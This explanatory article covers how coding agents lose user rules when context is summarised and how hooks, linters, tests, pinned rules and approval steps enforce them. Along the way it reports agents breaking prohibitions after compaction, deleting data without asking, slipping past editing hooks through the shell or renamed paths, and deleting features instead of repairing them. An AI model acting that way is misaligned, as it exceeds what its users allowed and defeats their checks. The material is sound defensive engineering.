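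The losses depended heavily on the kind of constraint. Summaries dropped only 6.2 percent of feature requirements, which say what to build, but 35.9 percent of instructions about how to work and 36.8 percent of scope exclusions, which say what the agent must not do or change. In the invoicing program, the requirement to store money as whole cents is probably the safest of the three rules, because it describes the product and the agent can see it in existing code. The ban on editing the migrations folder is a scope exclusion, and asking before deleting is an instruction about how to work, so both are more likely to be dropped.

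This partly explains why Salle and colleagues found fewer losses than Wang and colleagues, who studied only constraints that could be removed without changing the task. But it can't be the whole explanation, since even scope exclusions survived 63 percent of the time in SWE-chat. The models and harnesses also differed.

### Good task scores despite missing rules

An agent can lose its rules and still do well on a benchmark. Salle and colleagues ran agents on long tasks such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding command-line programs, and varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest.

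Scores barely changed for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both of which have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on the research papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above. The study used only a few tasks from each benchmark, with two runs per setting, so it could have missed modest effects. On a third benchmark, which involved training small models, the results varied too much to support a conclusion.

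The researchers also counted the rules missing from summaries on ProgramBench, the benchmark for rebuilding programs. Each task came with three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, even though the prompt called for constraints that should persist.

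Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The GPT models also compacted more often and so wrote most of the later summaries, which may account for part of the rise in omissions over successive summaries.

Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks compaction-friendly because the goal stays the same and the agent's progress is saved in files. If a summary omits how a function works, the agent can check the file. The rules against cheating were only in the first message, so the agent could not look them up elsewhere. Changes a user makes to the requirements during a session may also exist only in the conversation.

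### Whether agents break the rules they lose

The number of missing rules doesn't show how much harm compaction does. Let *d* be the share of summaries that omit a rule, *v*₀ the chance that the agent breaks the rule when it is missing, and *v*₁ the chance that it breaks the rule when it is present. Then:

share of sessions with a violation = *dv*₀ + (1 − *d*)*v*₁

In the re-created inbox task, *d* was 0.75, *v*₀ was 0.37 and *v*₁ was 0.08, which gives the observed 30 percent. If *v*₀ and *v*₁ are nearly equal, losing the rule makes little difference, perhaps because nothing later in the session leads the agent to break it.

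Salle and colleagues checked whether agents violated constraints more often when the summary had dropped them. In ProgramBench runs with no violation before the first compaction, agents violated a dropped constraint in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6 percent) and a kept one in 3 of 1,040 (0.3 percent), counting up to the next compaction or the end of the run. In SWE-chat, among constraints that became relevant again, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29 percent) and 26 of the 137 it had kept (19 percent). Both differences could easily be due to chance, and the researchers do not claim that dropping constraints caused more violations.

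Many of the violations clearly had causes other than compaction. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a ProgramBench rule in 12 runs, and in 10 of them it first did so before any compaction. The GPT models mostly broke rules that a summary had already dropped, but their summaries dropped most rules nearly every time, so the timing is weak evidence that the omissions led to the violations.

An experiment can give a clearer answer if the rule is sure to matter after compaction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, then a series of harmless tasks, and then a user request that would break the rule. A program, rather than a model, checked whether the agent's final action was a violation. The main experiment covered nine tasks and seven models.

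No agent broke the rule while it was visible, but after the context was summarised, agents broke it in 30 percent of trials. The rate ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, with Gemini 3.5 Flash at 4 percent. The requests were designed to be tempting, and agents that never received the rule took the prohibited action in 47 percent of trials.

Three models judged by majority vote whether the rule had survived in 81 of the summaries. The agent never broke the rule in the 18 cases where they found that it had survived, and broke it 40 percent of the time in the other 63. Chen then tested whether the missing rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 percent of trials when Chen gave it a summary that omitted the rule, and in none when Chen added the rule back to the same summary. It also followed the rule every time when given the full history.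 That history was only 5,900 tokens long, so the result does not show that a model would still follow a rule in a much longer context.

Whether an agent breaks its rules can depend more on which model writes the summary than on which model acts on it. On five of the tasks, GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7 percent of trials with its own summaries and 53 percent with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek broke them in 93 percent of trials with its own summaries and 13 percent with GLM's. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, but the differences are large. Using a cheap model for summaries could therefore cause an agent that would otherwise follow its rules to break them.

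Chen's experiment forced the summaries to be very short, so its 30 percent figure is not an estimate for everyday use. When Chen raised the limit from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23 to 88 percent, and violations fell from 28 to 7 percent. The effect of compaction also depended on the type of rule. It raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies that a model couldn't guess, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's social security number.

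### Keeping rules outside the summary

The simplest protection is to keep a rule outside the text that gets compacted. In Chen's experiments, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the same rule came from the user, 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory and 33 when it came from a tool. A file of rules is therefore safe only if the harness reloads it after each compaction. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenClaw's MEMORY.md file effectively survives compaction, and that Yue's agent added her instruction to that file after the deletions.

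Users often can't edit the system message, and many rules come up only during the work. For these cases, Chen proposes pinning, in which the harness stores each rule separately and adds it back word for word after every compaction. The pinned text took about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero in all seven models. Pinning did not make agents refuse more legitimate requests. Three models completed 99 percent of the allowed actions with pinned rules, compared with 90 percent when the rule was in the full context.

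Each of Chen's scenarios has one explicit rule, which is easy to find. In a real session, a system has to identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any constraints into a list, which the harness attached to the summary. The list kept 90 to 95 percent of constraints in the three kinds of context. Merely asking the summarising model to pay special attention to constraints kept fewer than 40 percent in the chats.

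The researchers also tested whether a model would then follow the constraints, by asking it to choose between an action that complied and one that did not. It chose correctly about 54 percent of the time without the list, barely better than chance, and 93 to 96 percent of the time with it. Choosing between two options is easier than following constraints through hours of real work, so these figures mainly show that the model had the information it needed.

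Another option is to keep everything the user wrote. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, tested this on a single coding session in which a Qwen3.8-27B agent had decided how to solve a problem but had not yet written the code. They restarted the session repeatedly from just before its first compaction. The agent stuck to its decision in all 15 runs without compaction, in 13 of 35 with an ordinary summary, and in 24 of 35 with their own method, which keeps the user's messages and the agent's visible replies word for word but removes its reasoning and tool output.

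They repeated the comparison with GPT-6.1 Terra. It kept to the decision in none of 20 runs after an ordinary summary and in 14 of 20 with a version of their method. The ordinary summaries all described the earlier work as a finished investigation that had found no solution, although the agent had found one. The agent made this decision itself, so the study is only indirect evidence about rules set by a user. But it shows that a recent model's summaries can consistently misrepresent what the agent had settled.

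A pinned rule can also stay in force after the user has changed it. If the owner of the invoicing program says that the agent may now delete test customers without asking, the harness has to update its list, or it will keep restoring the old rule. This would be the same problem that Zhu and Yuan found with outdated reminders. Keeping every user message avoids this, because the cancellation stays in the context along with the rule, but the messages take up more space. The chats in CONPACT had an average of 257 user messages per 100,000 tokens, while the research sessions had one.

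## Turning constraints into linter rules, tests and blocked actions

Pinning puts a rule's text back into the context, but the agent still has to act on it. A program that checks the rule works even if the model forgets it, because the harness runs the program whenever a certain event occurs, such as a file edit. The program is stored in a file outside the context, so a long session or a bad summary cannot affect it.

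A program also returns the same result for the same input, whereas a model may rate the same code differently in two conversations. Checks that look up outside data, such as a list of current software releases, are an exception because their results can change when the data change.

Another advantage is that a program's checks don't depend on how the agent read the task, provided that someone else decided what to check. A circular test, which the agent bases on its own misreading, lacks this advantage.

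### Advice, checks, blocks and design

Developers can impose a constraint in four ways, which differ in what happens when the model tries to break it.

The weakest kind of constraint is advice, a sentence in a prompt or an instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. If the model ignores it, nothing happens. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that coding agents followed explicit instructions in such files at a mean rate of 59.8 percent. They followed 54.4 percent of the instructions in every commit (saved set of changes) where the instructions applied, and never followed 37.3 percent. Because failures were concentrated in certain instructions, a team may gain most by writing programs to enforce the rules its agents never follow. Wording matters too. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 followed direct instructions 78.0 percent of the time and conditional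 ones 64.2 percent.

Some of what developers call enforcement is still advice. DAPLab, at Columbia University, criticises rules files because agents can disregard them, but its own "enforce" step for coding conventions puts the relevant policies at the top of the prompt, where agents can also disregard them.

Linters and tests usually check work after the agent has done it. Checking at that point doesn't prevent the violation, so it suits mistakes that are easy to undo.

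An action can be blocked after the model requests it but before the harness carries it out. In Claude Code, developers can do this with hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at fixed points. Anthropic recommends hooks over prompt instructions for rules that must apply every time, because hooks turn "suggestions into app-level code". In one of its examples, a hook reads each shell command and blocks any that contains `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. Anthropic warns that a command the hook doesn't block is not yet approved, because it must still go through the normal permission checks. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) reports a small experiment in which agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, including two steps with a rules file in place. A gate outside the model blocked every forbidden request.

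The strongest option is to make the rule impossible for the agent to break. If the agent's database account has no permission to delete records, the agent can't delete them through that account, whatever it writes. But this also blocks deletions the owner wants, so the owner needs another way to make them.

### The invoicing rules as programs

The owner's first rule, never to edit the migrations folder, left it unclear whether the agent may add files. A program needs a definite answer, so suppose the owner decides that the agent may add migrations but not change existing ones. This Python script can then run as a hook before each use of Claude Code's file-editing tools:

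```python
import json, os, sys

request = json.load(sys.stdin)
path = os.path.realpath(request["tool_input"]["file_path"])
folder = os.path.realpath("migrations")

if path.startswith(folder + os.sep) and os.path.exists(path):
    print(f"Blocked: {os.path.basename(path)} is an existing migration. "
          "Leave it unchanged and put this change in a new migration.",
          file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)
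```

The harness passes the model's request to the script, which works out the file's full path and checks whether the file is in the folder and already exists. If so, the script prints a message and exits with status 2, which tells Claude Code to cancel the edit. Suppose the agent tries to add the discount column to `0007_invoices.py`. The file stays as it was, and the agent receives this as the result of its request:

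```
Blocked: 0007_invoices.py is an existing migration. Leave it unchanged and put this change in a new migration.
```

The hook then allows the agent to create `0008_add_discount.py`. If the agent later needs to correct that file, however, the hook will raise a false alarm because the file now exists. The owner could fix this by having the script look for the file in the last commit instead of on disk.

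The hook covers only the editing tools, so the agent could still change an old migration with a shell command. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) lists this problem among its corrections to an earlier version. The hooks in its evaluation covered two editing tools, and agents could get around them by writing through the shell or Python, moving a file, or spelling a folder's name differently. The hook Fawcett released never blocked anything, because it crashed on every call and the harness treated the crash as a harmless error.

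An owner should test a hook by attempting an edit it should block. A second check, run before merging, can compare the list of changed files with the last approved version and reject any change to an existing migration. This check works no matter which tool made the change.

The second rule, to store money as whole cents, suits a linter. A linter can parse source code into a syntax tree, a structure that represents each part of the program and how the parts fit together. In Python, the line `discount: float` becomes a node for a declaration, with a name and a type. A plain text search for "float" would also find the word in comments, whereas this rule looks only at declarations:

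```python
import ast, sys

MONEY = ("price", "total", "discount")
path = sys.argv[1]
failed = False

for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(open(path).read())):
    if isinstance(node, ast.AnnAssign) and isinstance(node.target, ast.Name):
        name, kind = node.target.id, ast.unparse(node.annotation)
        if any(word in name for word in MONEY) and kind in ("float", "Decimal"):
            print(f"{path}:{node.lineno}: {name} holds money as {kind}. "
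                  "Store whole cents in an int and end the name in _cents.")
            failed = True

sys.exit(failed)
```

If the harness runs this after each edit and returns the output to the agent, a decimal discount field produces:

```
invoice.py:12: discount holds money as float. Store whole cents in an int and end the name in _cents.
```

The agent can change the declaration on line 12 to `discount_cents: int` and update the code that used the old field. The linter runs again and prints nothing. The linter's message reminds the agent of the rule only when the agent has broken it, right after the edit that needs fixing.

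This linter judges fields by their names, so it would miss a decimal field called `fee`. It would also flag `discount_rate: float`, which holds 0.15 and isn't an amount of money. It is therefore not a sound verifier for the owner's rule, but it can still prevent most violations. Suppose the agent breaks the rule in a share *v* of its edits, and the linter catches a share *d* of those violations, which the agent then repairs. The chance that at least one violation remains after *n* edits is:

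1 − (1 − *v*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

If an agent follows the rule in 99 percent of its edits, it has a 50 percent chance of breaking the rule at least once in 69 edits. A linter that catches 95 percent of violations cuts the chance that one remains to about 3 percent. This assumes that the linter's misses are random, but a linter that doesn't recognise `fee` will miss every violation that involves it.

The linter also can't tell whether the discount is right. The owner needs a test for that, such as `assert discount_cents([196, 196, 196]) == 88`, which fails if the agent's code takes 15 percent off each line. The owner has to supply the 88, or at least confirm it, because an agent that misread the request would write 87 into the test.

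A database column for whole numbers can't store decimals, but some databases round a decimal to fit instead of rejecting it. If a program stores prices in cents and an agent tries to enter a price of 1.96 dollars as 1.96, such a database would store 2, which the program would read as two cents. The program therefore still needs a test that the stored value is correct.

The third rule, to ask before deleting data, needs a human decision. The owner can take away the agent's permission to delete records and give it a separate deletion tool, which the harness runs only after the owner approves. When the agent asks to delete the old test customers, the owner might see "Delete 41 customers? 3 have unpaid invoices." If the owner declines, the agent receives a result such as "Not approved. No records have changed" and has to continue without the deletion.

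Here the harness requests approval automatically, so the agent doesn't have to remember to ask. The owner also sees which customers the agent counted as "old test customers". An approval step like this would probably have protected Summer Yue's inbox, because it works even if a summary leaves out an instruction. But someone has to be available to respond, and has to read the request before approving it.

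### Retrying until a program accepts the answer

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) compared a model's checks with a program's on four tasks. In the Game of 24, the model uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. In graph colouring, it assigns colours to points so that no two connected points share a colour. In Blocksworld, it plans moves to rearrange blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with its terms disguised.

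The model was GPT-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Each task had 100 problems, and the model had up to 15 rounds for each. In each round, either the model or a program judged the latest answer. If the answer was rejected, the model tried again with its earlier attempts and the feedback in its context. The programs accepted every right answer and no wrong ones. The graph colouring program was a short loop that checks whether the two ends of each connection have different colours.

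The researchers also tried repeating the original question, with no feedback or history, until the program accepted an answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Model judges its own answers | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Program says only that the answer is wrong | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
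| Program names the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Plain retrying, up to 15 attempts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Plain retrying, up to 25 attempts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

Self-critique lowered accuracy on every task except Blocksworld, largely because the model rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its judgment, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans.

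Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from having many guesses and a sound verifier, and that the content of the feedback matters little. Their results support this on three of the tasks. But in Blocksworld, feedback that named the first error raised accuracy to 87 percent, compared with 60 percent for feedback that only marked the answer wrong and 68 percent for plain retrying. So a linter message that identifies the fault may be worth writing, even if it doesn't always help.

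Retrying also has limits, because a verifier cannot select a right answer that the model never produces. On Blocksworld, 15 attempts solved only 68 percent of the problems. If the model had a 40 percent chance of solving every problem on each attempt, 15 attempts would have solved nearly all of them, so it must have had almost no chance on some.

The model is more than three years old, and newer ones judge at least some kinds of answer much better. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, changed no right answers to wrong ones when it reviewed its SAT solutions. So the table is poor evidence of how well current models check their work. But the programs' advantage doesn't depend on the model's age, since a program that accepts every right answer can't make a model abandon one.

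The program in these puzzles checks the whole task, whereas a linter rule usually checks a single condition. Retrying until the code passes the linter would remove the decimal fields that the rule detects, but the invoices could still be wrong.

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had earlier shown that an outside tool helps more on some questions than others. They had GPT-3.5 check its answers with a search engine or by running code, then repeated the procedure without the tool. On AmbigNQ, a set of factual questions, the share of exactly right answers rose from 51.8 to 62.0 percent with search and to 55.2 percent without it. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, accuracy rose from 72.5 to 78.2 percent with code execution and to 77.0 percent without it. Search gave the model facts it didn't have, while the maths problems already contained the information it needed.

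### A hook for outdated packages

Newer experiments test these methods on coding agents. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) presents a hook that stops agents from using outdated dependencies, the outside packages a program relies on. Agents often recall a version number from their training data, and an old version may have security flaws that a newer one fixes.

When an agent is about to write a list of dependencies, the hook looks up the latest release of each package. It blocks the edit if the list doesn't allow that release or the package doesn't exist. The hook's message describes the problem and, for real packages, gives the version to use, such as numpy 2.5.4 instead of 1.26.4.

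Agents attempted 60 tasks that would probably need a package but didn't mention one, three times each with the hook and three times without it. Without it, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 42 of 146 valid runs (29 percent) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 54 of 139 (39 percent). With it, Opus first wrote an outdated version in 42 of 144 runs, but ended on the latest release in 39 of those. DeepSeek also ended on the latest release in 52 of the 54 runs where it first wrote an outdated version with the hook on. The hook didn't improve Opus's first choices, but it led Opus to correct nearly all of the outdated ones.

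The five failures contradict Sharma and colleagues' claim that the hook guarantees that no dependency is outdated. In two of them, Opus declared the package in a part of the file that the hook didn't read. In another, Opus deliberately kept an older version for compatibility, which may have been the right decision. The researchers also looked only at the version each agent declared, and a hook that requires the latest release could force an agent to use one that doesn't work with the rest of the project.

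The other two failures happened because DeepSeek didn't trust the message. The hook recommended releases newer than DeepSeek's training data, and in 11 runs the model treated the message as a possible prompt injection, meaning instructions planted by an attacker in text the model reads. It usually still accepted the recommendation. Opus never raised this possibility, possibly because the two harnesses presented the message differently. Claude Code labeled it as feedback from a hook and instructed the model to treat such feedback as coming from the user. OpenCode, the harness that ran DeepSeek, presented it as an error from the file-writing tool, without identifying who wrote it.

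A block also works when the agent has been told to skip a check. When the researchers told Claude Code to add a package without looking it up, it tried to, and the hook blocked the edit because the package didn't exist.

### Rules that the agent would otherwise have to discover

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) tested rules about how a particular project organises its code, such as a rule that code that handles data must not depend on code that handles web pages. Wynter planted 31 violations and other defects in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects. Agents tried to repair each change five times on their own and five times with findings from a checker that Wynter's company sells. The findings gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair.

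A repair counted only if the code compiled and kept the feature that the change was meant to add.

| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with the checker's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

The comparison shows that specific findings help, but it doesn't show that a program works better than written advice. Agents working alone were asked in general terms to review the change against the project's conventions, and only four of the ten projects came with instruction files for agents, so in many cases they would have had to work out the rule themselves. They repaired the defect in at least 14 of 15 runs when it was visible in the code itself, but succeeded in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs when the rule was about the project's structure. Agents with the checker's findings could also make a second attempt.

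Standard tools did not cover the projects' rules either. Nine free analysis tools on their default settings together detected 8 of the 31 defects. A general review by GitHub Copilot, an AI tool, did not significantly change how often agents repaired the code. A team that wants a linter to enforce its own conventions therefore has to write or configure rules for them.

Haiku treated the checker's findings as a complete list. One change had broken four calls to the same function, but the checker reported only one. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed that call and left the other three broken, although it had repaired all four every time without the checker. The larger models changed the function itself, which fixed all four calls. An error message should therefore list every known location of the fault or include an instruction to look for similar faults elsewhere.

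Some agents removed the feature instead of repairing it. The checker discouraged this by reporting deleted files. In an earlier study by Wynter, agents needed a person's approval to delete a file and nobody was there to give it, so they had to repair the code. They succeeded in 91 to 100 percent of cases, although the changes differed and the study ran each only once.

The agents had no compiler in these experiments. Of the 851 repairs that passed the first scoring, 50 failed to compile, all in Rust or C++. A compiler also checks code after it is written, and the agents would have seen these failures in its error messages.

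### Warnings while the model writes

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that gives models security warnings as they write code. After each line, the harness runs Semgrep, a program that looks for risky patterns in code. If Semgrep raises an alert, the harness removes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning to the prompt, and lets the model continue from there.

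Giving DeepSeek a security tool's warnings raised the share of its programs that were both working and secure from 52.5 to 64.4 percent, on tasks chosen because such tools tend to flag their solutions. Having the model criticise and rewrite its own program without the tool raised the share to 63.5 percent. In this setting, the tool's main advantage over self-criticism was that it required fewer tokens. Using the warnings took 1.7 times as many tokens as writing the program once, while self-criticism took 18.3 times as many.

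The results were worse when the tool didn't fit the task. No tested method, including self-criticism, improved results on all three benchmarks. On one, the tools flagged at most 5.6 percent of the programs that worked but were insecure, so they rarely produced useful feedback. On another, Semgrep flagged a network setting that the task required. Models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite an instruction in the prompt to put the task first.

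That last result is a reason for caution with hooks as well as linters. Models often follow a tool's message even when it is wrong for the task. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out alerts that conflict with the user's request. They also found that clean reports overstated the benefit. In all 12 comparisons, the methods that used a security tool significantly raised the share of working programs with no alerts, but an independent judge confirmed a significant gain in security in only two.

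### Making an agent show that it followed the rules

Some rules are hard to turn into a program because they need judgment. In *ZORO*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to enforce such rules with a system that attaches the relevant ones to each step of the agent's plan. Before the agent can mark a step as complete, it has to submit evidence that it followed the rules for that step, such as the relevant code and, for some rules, a test. If evidence is missing, the command to mark the step as complete fails and lists the rules that still need it.

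In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on nine programming tasks, with one session per task in each of four conditions. It followed 51 percent of the rules when they were only in AGENTS.md. Making it mark steps as complete raised this to 55 percent, attaching the rules to the plan as well raised it to 68 percent, and also requiring evidence raised it to 80 percent. More than half of the improvement came before evidence was required, much of it from putting the rules where the agent would need them. The full system used about four times as many tokens as ordinary coding.

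Agents still broke a fifth of the rules, even though they had to submit evidence to finish each step. The program can check that the agent submitted something, but the agent decides what counts as evidence and writes its own tests. The system therefore guarantees a form of self-review, but the agent can still approve its own mistakes. Ma and colleagues also attribute many of the failures to ambiguous rules that the agent followed literally.

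The system helped most with rules about how to work, such as running a migration after changing a database. The agent followed 35 percent of these rules in the baseline and 87 percent with the full system. Compliance with rules about the code itself rose only from 59 to 75 percent. An agent can learn from existing code how to name a field, but not that it should ask before deleting data.

### From instruction files to executable checks

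In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) tried to convert the contributor guidelines of 12 open-source projects into programs that check whether the rules were followed. Claude Opus 5 extracted 1,759 separate rules and kept the 989 that both applied to an agent's work and left evidence a program could inspect. It then dropped 166 that were only recommendations and wrote a checking program for each of the remaining 823. One project, for instance, limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters, which a program can count.

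About 64 percent of these programs only approximate their rule, so around 300 of the original 1,759 rules, or one in six, got an exact check. Two experienced programmers examined 150 of the programs and accepted 87.2 percent. The average rule was 12 words long, and the average program was 43 lines long.

Dang and colleagues used the programs to grade agents but didn't show them the results, so the experiment doesn't measure how much more the agents would have complied if they had received the error messages. Giving agents the rules in a file, instead of a link to the guidelines, raised average compliance by 8.75 percentage points, to about 66 percent. About half of the violations in otherwise successful runs concerned how the agent worked, such as failing to run the tests before saving its changes. A linter that checks only the finished code can't detect these violations, but a hook on the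 relevant command could.

*TellOnce* (2026) describes a more cautious way to convert rules. The system writes ordinary programs only for a few simple kinds of rule, such as a word limit or a required field, and uses a model to judge rules that need interpretation. If it can't validate a reliable check, the rule remains as advice. Before it turns a check on, it generates three to nine examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it, and even one example of a violation would have revealed that Fawcett's hook crashed.

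Existing linters already have settings for many common rules. *Still Manual?* (2026) describes a method in which a model rewrites a coding standard in a structured form and then selects the matching linter options. The Rust compiler project gives similar advice in rustc-dev-guide's *Reviewing with LLMs*. Suppose a project has its own function for starting other programs, and nobody should use Rust's standard `Command::new` directly. The guide recommends having the model configure Clippy, a Rust linter, to forbid `Command::new` rather than search for violations itself. The model then interprets the rule only once, and a person can review the result. Running the linter also saves tokens, and people who don't use AI can run it too.

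Custom rules have taken more work. *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (2026) says teams write far fewer of them than they would like. To write one for Android Lint, which checks Android apps, a developer has to know how to recognise the violation and which part of the linter's interface to use. Coding agents may make this much less work.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a small team at OpenAI used its Codex agent to write every line of a product that reached about a million lines in five months. The team first tried one large AGENTS.md file, but found that it crowded out the task and went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents, and had Codex write custom linters for rules about naming, file size and which parts of the program may depend on which others. The linters' error messages explain how to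 fix the problem. When written guidance isn't enough, the team turns the rule into code.

Before the team automated this work, it spent every Friday cleaning up poor code from the agents. This suggests the automated rules were useful, but Lopopolo reports no comparison with a similar project that lacked them, and the team introduced many other tools over the same period. The team also uses few checks that block merges, because it finds mistakes easy to correct afterwards. Correcting mistakes afterwards may be reasonable for a badly named field, but it would be a poor policy for deleting customer records.

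*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) treats repeating linter-enforced rules in AGENTS.md as a mistake, because they take up context and may distract the model from rules that no tool checks. This makes sense for spacing or line length, which a formatter can fix automatically. But the whole-cents rule affects how the agent designs the discount calculation. If the agent first learns of the rule from the linter, it may have to rewrite code it has just finished, so the owner should probably keep that line in the file.

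## Using scripts to check data instead of reading it

The invoicing program's linter inspects code, so it can't detect errors in the invoices already in the database. Suppose the owner asks the agent to check all 10,000 invoices to confirm that each total equals the sum of the invoice's lines and that no invoice number repeats. The agent could read the invoices itself or write a script to check them.

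### Why reading thousands of rows goes wrong

An agent that reads the invoices judges each one separately, so small error rates compound, as they do with a long list of constraints. With 99.9 percent accuracy per invoice and independent errors, it would make ten errors on average in 10,000 invoices and have about a 0.005 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of making none. It would need 99.993 percent accuracy to have an even chance of making no errors.

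Most of the ten errors would be false alarms, because most invoices are correct. If 20 invoices are wrong, the agent will probably flag all 20 along with about ten correct ones, so about a third of its flags would be false alarms.

The agent also has to keep its running totals in text. If the lines of different invoices are mixed together in the file, it must track many unfinished sums at once. To find repeated numbers, it has to compare each invoice with all the earlier ones, which makes nearly 50 million pairs. The owner's two conditions move further back in the context with every row it reads.

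*Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) identifies duplicates as a particular problem for attention. Attention takes a weighted average of its inputs, so a second copy of a record usually changes the result, even though a count of distinct records should stay the same. This applies to a single attention step, and a whole model can get around it, for example by writing out a list of the numbers it has seen, but it then has to keep that list accurate.

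### The invoice check as a script

Suppose the owner exports two files. One has a row for each invoice, with its number and total in cents. The other has a row for each invoice line, with discounts as negative amounts. This script checks both conditions:

```python
import csv
from collections import Counter, defaultdict

sums = defaultdict(int)
lines = 0
for row in csv.DictReader(open("lines.csv")):
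    sums[row["invoice"]] += int(row["cents"])
    lines += 1

seen = Counter()
for row in csv.DictReader(open("invoices.csv")):
    number, total = row["invoice"], int(row["total_cents"])
    seen[number] += 1
    if total != sums[number]:
        print(f"{number}: total {total}, lines add up to {sums[number]}")

for number, times in seen.items():
    if times > 1:
        print(f"{number} appears {times} times")

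print(f"{sum(seen.values())} invoices and {lines} lines checked")
```

The output might be:

```
1042: total 501, lines add up to 500
2310 appears 2 times
10000 invoices and 41876 lines checked
```

Invoice 1042 lists three items at $1.96 and a discount of 88 cents, but its stored total is based on a discount of 87 cents.

With a script, the model decides only what to check. The script runs that check on every row and keeps the sums and counts. The rows never enter the context, so the model reads only three lines of output. The script is also a file on disk, so it survives compaction, and the owner can review it once and run it again next month.

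### Program-aided reasoning

Researchers first used this division of labour for word problems. In *PAL* (2022), Gao, Madaan and colleagues had a model turn each problem into a Python program, then ran the program to get the answer. On GSM8K, this method with Codex, an early OpenAI code model, beat PaLM-540B, a much larger model that wrote out its reasoning in words, by 15 percentage points. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes a very similar method from 2022, Program of Thoughts, which used prompts tailored to each benchmark, while PAL used generic ones.

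These methods prevent arithmetic errors, but the model still has to translate the problem into code correctly. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an interpreter will run an incorrect program as written.

### How well models count what they read

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests models on questions that require nearly every item in a long text. In its synthetic part, the text is a list of short items such as phone messages or app reviews, each with a date and a user ID. A typical question is how many items belong to a given category. The researchers removed any item that two screening models both misclassified, so each judgement is easy on its own.

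Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 90.9 at 8,000 tokens to 62.4 at 128,000, GPT-5's from 85.6 to 46.4, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 74.4 to 48.0. These scores include partial credit for near misses, so the share of exactly right answers may be lower.

The researchers then gave four models the correct category of every item, so the models only had to find the relevant items and add them up. Scores rose by just 0.8 to 10.9 points, which suggests that misjudging individual items explains little of the difficulty.

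Some models also left some questions unanswered. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro ran out of output tokens on 45 percent of the questions. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32 percent and got about half of those right.

*OpenQlaw* (Pandey, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested counting separately from finding the objects to be counted. One model located flakes of material in 228 microscope images, and a second, Qwen3-VL-32B, had to say how many flakes the first had listed. It gave the exact number in 40 percent of trials when the list was ordinary text and in 42 percent when it was a structured record. With 51 to 80 flakes, these figures fell to 4 and 0 percent. With access to a counting function, it was right in all 684 trials. A program that counts a list can hardly get it wrong, so the perfect score mainly shows that the model called the function and copied the result every time.

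The model seems to have estimated when it counted by reading. In a separate pilot, 43 percent of its counts were multiples of five, and it once reported 100 flakes from a list of 97.

### Reading compared with running code

Song and colleagues used data from OOLONG to compare reading with code on tasks such as deciding whether more than 100 different users had reported an error. Each task had two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. On the 94 tasks that fit in the context, the best reading method scored 57.4 percent with Qwen 3.6 and 79.8 percent with Gemma 4. On a larger set of 1,200 tasks, both models scored 100 percent by writing and running a program. The records already had category labels, so the programs didn't have to interpret any text.

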